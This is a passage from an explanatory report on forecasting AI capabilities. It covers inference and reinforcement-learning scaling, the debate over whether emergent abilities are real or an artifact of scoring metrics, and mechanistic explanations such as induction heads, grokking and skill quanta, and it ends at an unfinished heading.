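Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Unit tests can do this for code and proof checkers for formal mathematics, but unit tests sometimes pass faulty programs. If 1% of attempts at a problem are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass the tests, the first answer to pass will be wrong two times in three, however many attempts the model makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the proportion of false passes grows with the number of attempts, because the model solves the easy problems early and false passes are more common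 on the hard ones. If wrong answers are harmful, further attempts can do more harm than good.

Pass@k also helps to show what reinforcement learning has changed. A common view, set out in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), is that this training mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do occasionally. Base models often catch up when both versions get many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task their base model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. A rise in pass@1 is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can solve a wider range of problems.

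### Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. He started from two charts of o1's AIME scores. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute therefore added about half as much, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3 roughly matched this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

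On this estimate, the required increase in reinforcement-learning compute is the square of the increase in inference compute that gives the same gain. Ord then compared both with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between early GPT generations, gave about the same gain as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Matching that gain through reinforcement learning would therefore take about a million times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

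Developers had still found reinforcement learning worthwhile because they started with so little of it. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that its competitors were close. He expected most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

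Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but disputes much of the rest of his argument. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, which contained few data points. Better methods may also have made the reinforcement-learning line steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which were much smaller than OpenAI's, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's estimate of the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

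Epoch AI also expects the cost of long reasoning to be temporary. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Each token was more expensive in December, so the total cost fell by only about two-thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a given level of capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, although benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that account for part of this fall.

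Progress in 2026 is evidence against the slowdown that Ord's argument seemed to imply. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's next estimate of the doubling time was about half that, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend. AISI gave every model at most 2.5 million tokens per task, so larger token budgets cannot explain the acceleration.

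Ord may still be right about the return on reinforcement learning with a fixed method. But developers kept changing their methods, and pretraining kept improving too. OpenAI's newest models reached much lower losses than GPT-4.5. His exchange rate is most useful for estimating what more compute would add to an existing training method, and much less useful for forecasting the best model a year or two later.

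### Stating the stage and the budget

A forecast should specify the training stage and the reasoning budget. A prediction that the next model will score 60% on a benchmark is hard to test, because the developer might reach that score only by using ten times as much compute on each answer. A testable version would be that, after 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning with a named recipe, the model will solve 60% of the problems in one attempt of at most 32,000 tokens. If the model gets several attempts, the forecast should also specify how many and how the final answer is chosen.

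AISI does something similar when it reports the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The cap keeps results comparable between models. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI could not calculate these lengths without the cap, because the models would succeed at nearly everything. But a capped score understates what someone with more money could do, so a safety team should also forecast performance at the largest budget a determined attacker could afford.

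## Testing whether a sudden gain is real

Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether sudden gains, like GPT-3's in three-digit addition, come from changes in the models or from how people measured them. Most of the evidence comes from models now several generations old, but the tests that researchers developed in response work on models of any generation.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered dozens of examples from earlier work, including an arithmetic benchmark that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until about 10²³ operations, at 68 billion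 parameters.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual one-directional design and scored well above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, so GPT-3's flat results had not shown the limit of that design.

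Wei and colleagues allowed that these scales could change. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. They thought better training data might be one reason.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

The best-known objection came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match rule gives credit only if every token is right, so

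exact-match score = p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

Most of the earlier progress barely shows up in the exact-match score. As per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 10 to 4, but the score rises only from about 0.0001% to 1%.

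On this account the jump is also predictable. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(exact-match score) = L × (loss per token)

If the loss per token follows a power law, the left-hand side does too. OpenAI fitted this kind of law to GPT-4's coding pass rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for real models, but they found that the formula reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

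"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether a sudden gain can result from the choice of metric. It used four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump as the models got larger. The paper then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

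They also looked for jumps across BIG-Bench, using a measure from the benchmark's creators called breakthroughness. It divides the total gain across model sizes by the typical gain from one size to the next:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

One measure of emergence divides the range of scores across model sizes by the median gap between one size and the next, so a sudden jump gives a high value. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 40/10 = 4, while scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 give 39/1 = 39. The value is negative if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest. High values appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be less striking if most BIG-Bench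 tasks used one of those two metrics anyway. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a jump could also appear by luck in any of up to 88,000 combinations.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small image-recognition networks whose accuracy on handwritten digits rose steadily with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified a whole group of images correctly, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but each published case still needs its own check, and they say that language models may have emergent abilities.

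### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that exact-match scoring hides gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers fell while scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the scores would rise.

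For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives the options, so lower is better. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both models are guessing, so an improvement is evidence of learning only if it takes the score below 0.75.

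When Du and colleagues applied this baseline to four of the published LaMDA results, only the largest model beat guessing, so the jump reappeared. They had to infer how the published scores were scaled, so this reanalysis is plausible but not certain. Schaeffer's later work on multiple-choice tests gives it some support, because switching to the Brier score did not make individual questions more predictable there either.

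Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks rose from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On MMLU and C-Eval, the same threshold appeared in the Brier score, measured against guessing, and in the probability the models gave to the correct option. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but present in models with lower loss.

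The thresholds are good evidence that some flat stretches remain when the metric changes, but the cause of those stretches is less clear. Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on the two mathematics benchmarks, where a model gets credit only for the exact final answer, so the original objection still applies there. On MMLU, some of the delay may come from learning the multiple-choice format, since in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, models needed less compute to score above chance after practice. The value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own text and tokenizer.

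In practice, though, people often need the exact answer. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. If a model's exact-match score goes from 1% to 82%, its usefulness has changed abruptly even though its per-token accuracy has not. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that they knew of no study of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds. A forecaster can accommodate both views by fitting a trend to a smooth metric, then converting the result into the strict metric that users care about.

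In 2024, Sheng Lu and colleagues offered a different explanation based on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to the summary in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), larger models are predictably better at using such examples, and fine-tuning on instructions also makes them better at following instructions. Many separate "emergent abilities" would then be one or two general skills measured by different tests. Wei and colleagues' main cases fit this explanation because their prompts included worked examples. If the explanation is right, a forecaster should track in-context learning itself and rerun a surprising test without the examples. An ability explained this way would still count as emergent under the 2022 definition, because the large model could do something that the small one could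 not.

### Checking a jump

The easiest check is to **change the metric**, since this needs no new training and often no new model outputs. For written answers, the evaluator can count wrong tokens or give credit for correct steps. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can divide the correct option's probability by the total probability of the listed options, then compare the result with guessing. The correct option's probability alone is not enough, because wrong options can become more likely too. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study of training runs in which the probabilities of correct and wrong answers began to diverge only near the end.

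The next step is to **raise the number of samples**. The model in the table with a per-token accuracy of 0.8 has an exact-match score of 1.2%, so on a test of 50 questions it has a 56% chance of getting none right and looking completely incapable. At a per-token accuracy of 0.7, the score is only 0.08%, and the evaluator needs about 3,750 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested performed above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. Multiple-choice tests need large samples because a small amount of ability is hard to distinguish from guessing. With four options, telling a true score of 26% from guessing takes about 7,200 questions.

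If the score is still flat, **plot it against loss instead of size**. Models of one size can differ greatly in how much text they have seen, and a chart against size mixes well-trained and poorly trained models together. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes fell on a single curve when they used loss. A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. With the amount of training data held fixed, the Chinchilla formula becomes

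L = L∞ + A / N^α

where L∞ is the loss that a model of unlimited size would have on that much data. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, the model needs at least

N = (A / (η − L∞))^(1/α)

parameters. With α = 0.34, halving the gap between η and L∞ multiplies the required size by 7.7. Abilities with thresholds close to the limit can therefore appear at very different sizes even if their loss thresholds are almost the same. If η is below L∞, no model trained on that amount of data will reach it, whatever its size.

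A jump can also come from a gap in the data, so the developer should **add intermediate sizes**. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters but none in between, a 26-fold gap. A score that went from 5% to 80% over that gap might have risen by a steady 16 points with each doubling in size. Training extra models near the apparent threshold would show whether it did. Where that is too expensive, the developer can use checkpoints to add points to a plot of score against loss. Du and colleagues found that checkpoints from their smaller models followed the same trend as the finished models, with more scatter.

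### Repeating the run with new random seeds

The last and most expensive check is to **train the same model again from different random seeds**. A seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size, so readers cannot tell from their charts whether a gain came from the model's size or from a lucky seed.

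In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with models that could handle the longer sums in one and models that mostly could not in the other. A chart with one model per size could therefore show a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

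An invented example shows why. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average over many runs | 22% | 39% | 56% | 73% |
| Most likely result of one run | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

A fifth of the runs at size 1 already succeed, and nothing special happens at size 3, but someone who trained only one model per size would probably report that the ability emerged at size 3. Five runs at size 1 would all fail a third of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

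Zhao and colleagues' addition models showed a similar pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the proportion of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. The runs' scores still formed clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. This counts against the view that a better metric always turns a jump into a smooth curve.

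The addition models did have one real threshold, at a much smaller size. Almost none succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head (a unit that relates tokens to each other) per layer. Once models passed this threshold, successful runs appeared abruptly alongside the failures. The minimum size for an ability can therefore be well below the size at which a typical run acquires it.

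To test larger language models without pretraining them from scratch dozens of times, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU-style questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the data was MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models fell into two clusters, one near 0% accuracy, which had failed to learn the answer format, and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all learned the format. The smaller models' loss on MMLU answers was also clustered, but their ordinary training loss was not, so a developer watching only training loss would have missed the split.

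The experiments do not show how often frontier models split in this way, because resetting two parts of a finished model is a rough substitute for repeating a whole pretraining run, and these clusters mainly reflect whether a model learned a format. But the results are enough to show that a single run at each size cannot locate a threshold. A developer who can afford only one large run should use repeated small runs to estimate both the chance of success and the score of a successful run.

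### Scores that fall as models grow

Some scores get worse as models get larger, which researchers call inverse scaling. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, was an early case. Wei and colleagues recount that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. Its creators had chosen the questions to make GPT-3 fail, so the trend may partly reflect that choice. On a multiple-choice version, small Gopher models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above chance.

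McKenzie and colleagues ran a competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. In 2023 Jason Wei and others tested still larger models on the winning tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that performance on most of these tasks followed a U shape, falling and then recovering as models grew. A forecaster who had extended the downward trend would have got the direction wrong. A metric with partial credit would not necessarily have helped, since a score can fall under any metric.

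Variation between seeds can also make average accuracy fall and then rise as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained models to count upwards from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each size, and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. As they widened the models without adding layers, average accuracy fell before it rose, because a smaller proportion of runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Among the runs that scored above 50%, accuracy improved throughout. Nobody has shown that this explains the results on the prize-winning tasks, but developers could check for it before concluding that larger models are worse at a task.

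### Different meanings of emergence

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, observe that papers on language models use the word both for sudden or surprising jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. They say that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use it for abrupt gains.

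In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole becomes possible and still predicts what it will do. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. To show it, researchers would have to look inside a model for new, compact representations that explain its performance, so a benchmark chart is not enough. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic but cannot adapt its methods to anything else. They think language models have shown capability at best.

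Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also considers the arguments over metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning irrelevant, but reaches a more favourable conclusion. He argues that the abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of huge numbers of simple units and cannot in practice be derived from the behaviour of any one of them. An ability could be emergent in this sense even if it improved perfectly smoothly. The relevant definition for extrapolating scores is the one Wei and colleagues used, under which an ability is emergent if it cannot be predicted from the results of smaller models.

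On that narrower question, the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues accepted that strict metrics can hide gradual progress, and Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps may be real. Du and colleagues found smooth trends in loss beneath some sudden gains, and Zhao and colleagues found them in the chance of a successful run. None of the four groups thinks that scores staying near zero are evidence that a larger model will also fail.

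## Explaining why an ability appears at a certain scale

An evaluator can confirm that a jump in ability is real without knowing why it came at a particular model size. An evaluator who knew the cause would know what to measure before the next jump. Researchers have looked for causes in circuits, which are groups of components that form during training and carry out one calculation together, and in how often training text calls for particular skills. Much of their evidence comes from tiny networks, and they have tested only some of these explanations in language models with billions of parameters.

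### Induction heads

The best-studied circuit of this kind is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked through the training of 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It helps a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the model is reading a story about the Dursleys and has just reached "Durs" for the second time. An attention head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses these records to find what followed "Durs" last time, and raises the probability of "leys". This works even on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on having memorised the phrase. It can also cause errors, as when models with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

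Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference stayed below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for a large model is the first 1% or 2% of training.

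The timing could have been a coincidence, so the researchers intervened. Induction heads normally need two layers, and one-layer models never gained much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a head could match on the previous token directly, one-layer models did gain it, and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers did not run removal experiments on the largest models, where the evidence is a correlation across about 15 checkpoints. Some broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

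The main difficulty for a forecaster is that the transition came at about the same number of tokens in models of different sizes, and took them to about the same level. A model needs a minimum depth and a minimum length of training to form induction heads, but this does not explain why an ability would appear at 13 billion parameters and not at 6 billion. If many emergent abilities are in-context learning, as Sheng Lu and colleagues proposed, something else must make larger models better at it.

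A formula for the timing exists only for a simplified case. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head forms in a modified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the input length, so if the input were twice as long, the head would take about four times as long to form.

### Delayed generalisation

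Sometimes a network learns its training examples early but starts answering new ones correctly only after much more training, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%.

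By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

for five values of the frequency w. Once they knew the frequencies, they could go back and measure how well earlier versions of the network performed with only those five, and how well without them.

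These measurements divide training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the addition circuit, while its loss on training and unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after the circuit was built, when weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

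This hidden progress would be a useful warning if anyone could measure it in time, but Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when a jump will come. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limitation more generally, noting that researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

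Understanding the mechanism has led to some successful predictions, though not of when abilities will appear. According to the review, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, which weight decay favours because it is more efficient. They used this explanation to predict, and then observed, that a network could return to memorising if trained further on too little data, and that delayed generalisation could be only partial.

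Grokking is probably a poor model of ordinary pretraining. Language models are usually trained on each text only once or a few times, so they have less chance to memorise it before they generalise. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, the delay between learning the training pairs and generalising to unseen pairs disappeared, although the loss on both sets still fell sharply at some point in training.

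### Many small skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. They suppose that predicting text requires an enormous number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If we number the skills in order of frequency, the share of predictions that need skill k is

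pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss is b on text that needs a skill the model lacks, and a on text that needs one it has. After the model has learned n skills, its average loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the integral of k^(−(α+1)) / Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−α) / (αZ). Therefore

L − a ≈ (b − a) / (αZ) × n^(−α)

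This is a power law in the number of skills. With α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the exact sums are:

| Skills learned | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

When the model learns skill number 100, its loss on text that needs this skill drops from 1 to 0, but its average loss over all text falls by only about 1% of what remained. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the model's size, N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α), like the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula.

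Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The problem was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the result shows that the mechanism is possible but not that language works the same way.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several skills, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more recent support from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by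 groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to count skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. On logarithmic axes, the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory implied −1.08, but they had derived that value from a power law for the whole loss, although the theory describes only the reducible part. The parameter exponent of 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla formula would imply −1.35, which fits about equally well, so the measurement is too rough to distinguish between the two predictions.

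Comparing the exponents for parameters and data is a better test. If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, then the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens satisfies D × pₙ = τ. The number of skills then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the data exponent should be 0.34/1.34 ≈ 0.25, not far from Hoffmann and colleagues' original 0.28. With the corrected constants, however, the theory predicts 0.26, while the fitted value is 0.37.

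*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure for training steps, where loss usually declines faster than the theory predicts. It offers an alternative in which models learn skills one after another, and the time to reach skill n is proportional to n. Under this alternative the two exponents are equal, which is closer to the corrected values of 0.35 and 0.37.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a forecaster who knew how often a skill helps to predict the training text could forecast when a model would learn it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where text is scarce. In these cases, both the model's capacity and the amount of distinct text limit the number of skills learned, so a larger model gains little if the text contains too few examples of the remaining skills.

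### Tasks that combine skills

A task can also appear suddenly because it needs several skills at once. As with tokens in exact-match scoring, a model that gets each of m skills right with probability q, independently of the others, succeeds with probability qᵐ:

| Success rate on each skill | Task needing two skills | Task needing five skills | Task needing ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
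| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The evaluator has to test each skill separately to see the gradual improvement. Real skills are unlikely to fail independently. If a task requires five skills at 90% each, the success rate could be as low as 50% if the failures never coincide and as high as 90% if they always do.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this effect in small image generators. They trained a model on four of the eight possible combinations of shape, colour and size, and asked it to draw the others. Combinations that differed in one feature from a training example appeared after about 20 passes through the data. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly after about 40, because the model learned colour more slowly than shape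 and size. Some of the suddenness came from the score, which multiplied three probabilities, but the delay in learning colour was a real finding. In a test with photographs of faces, combinations appeared in a similar order, with one exception.

Okawa and colleagues also describe how the delay should grow with the number of skills. If a model has probability p of learning each skill in any one step, and never forgets, then the chance that it has learned all m skills after t steps is

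P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^m

With p = 0.1, the chance passes 50% after 7 steps for one skill, 20 steps for five and 48 steps for a hundred. The ability to do very complex tasks would therefore appear not long after the ability to do moderately complex ones. The researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a related conclusion by assuming that scaling laws hold and that each passage of text requires a random set of skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, and a larger one with half the reducible loss misunderstands 5%. If we join the passages in random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in about 10% of the pairs. Each pair of passages requires twice as many skills as a single passage, which we can group into pairs. The proof that guarantees the smaller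 model some level of competence on single skills therefore guarantees the larger model the same level on pairs of skills. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

With the original Chinchilla constants, each halving takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or 100 times the compute. With the corrected constants, it takes about 50 times the compute. The result also implies that models go beyond the combinations in their training text. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, far more than a training set of a few trillion tokens could cover.

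The guarantee assumes that text mixes skills at random and that mistakes in comprehension closely track the reducible loss, and both assumptions are hard to check. It also concerns the average over many combinations of skills. Arora and Goyal cannot predict how quickly models will improve in a particular subject, such as mathematics, so their theory gives reason to expect more complex abilities in general but cannot be used to predict which ones will come next.

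### Following skills through pretraining

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in language models, reported in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training, using open models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were chains of simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

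The models learned the tasks in a similar order, even when they had different training data and came from different families. They learned copying first, then changes of case, word forms and translation, and later harder and composite tasks. The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%, and compared the order in 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. It fell to about 0.5 when they instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed share of its own best score. Models also differed in the number of tokens they needed to learn a task, so the order alone does not predict when a model will learn it.

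In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts, as the combination account predicts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. Success on the parts, as the researchers measured it, is therefore not strictly required for success on the composite. The checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show a change as brief as the formation of induction heads.

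For each task, Liu and colleagues then averaged a model's internal activity over prompts it had answered correctly. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves, so the researchers could estimate a composite task's curve from those of other tasks, without using its own scores. Depending on the model, the estimates explained an average of 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over training, with typical errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. When they used only simple tasks for the estimates, the typical error grew by 13.5 points on average, so composite tasks have something in common that cannot be seen in their parts.

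These estimates are not forecasts of new abilities, because the method needs correct answers to the task before it can record the activity, and it estimates accuracy at each checkpoint from other tasks' scores at that checkpoint. It could help a developer fill gaps in a training record. Liu and colleagues suggest a more immediate use for the stable order, which is to check whether a new model is acquiring skills ahead of or behind schedule.

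### Looking for warning signs inside a model

Evidence from inside a model is most useful for forecasting if it appears before the ability does. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes two ways to look for such evidence. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, so relying on probes risks false alarms. A stronger test is to copy a component's activity from a run in which the model answers correctly into one in which it fails. If the answer changes, the component contributes to the behaviour, but this test requires a model that can already succeed on at least one version of the task.

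Some of the work Kendiukhov reviews tracks how models learn new facts during further pretraining. A model first forms a rough circuit whose connections keep changing. The connections then settle, and later training mostly makes the circuit more efficient. New facts fit into the circuits more easily when they are related to facts the model has already learned. A settling circuit might also be a warning sign for other abilities, but this evidence concerns recalling facts, which is much simpler than carrying out a long task.

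Forecasts of a single training run can also be only so precise. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ altered the trained network as much as choosing all new starting values. Like Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs, this favours forecasting a probability rather than a single outcome. Some patterns still hold despite this sensitivity, since different model families acquire skills in a similar order.

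### Which explanations allow a forecast

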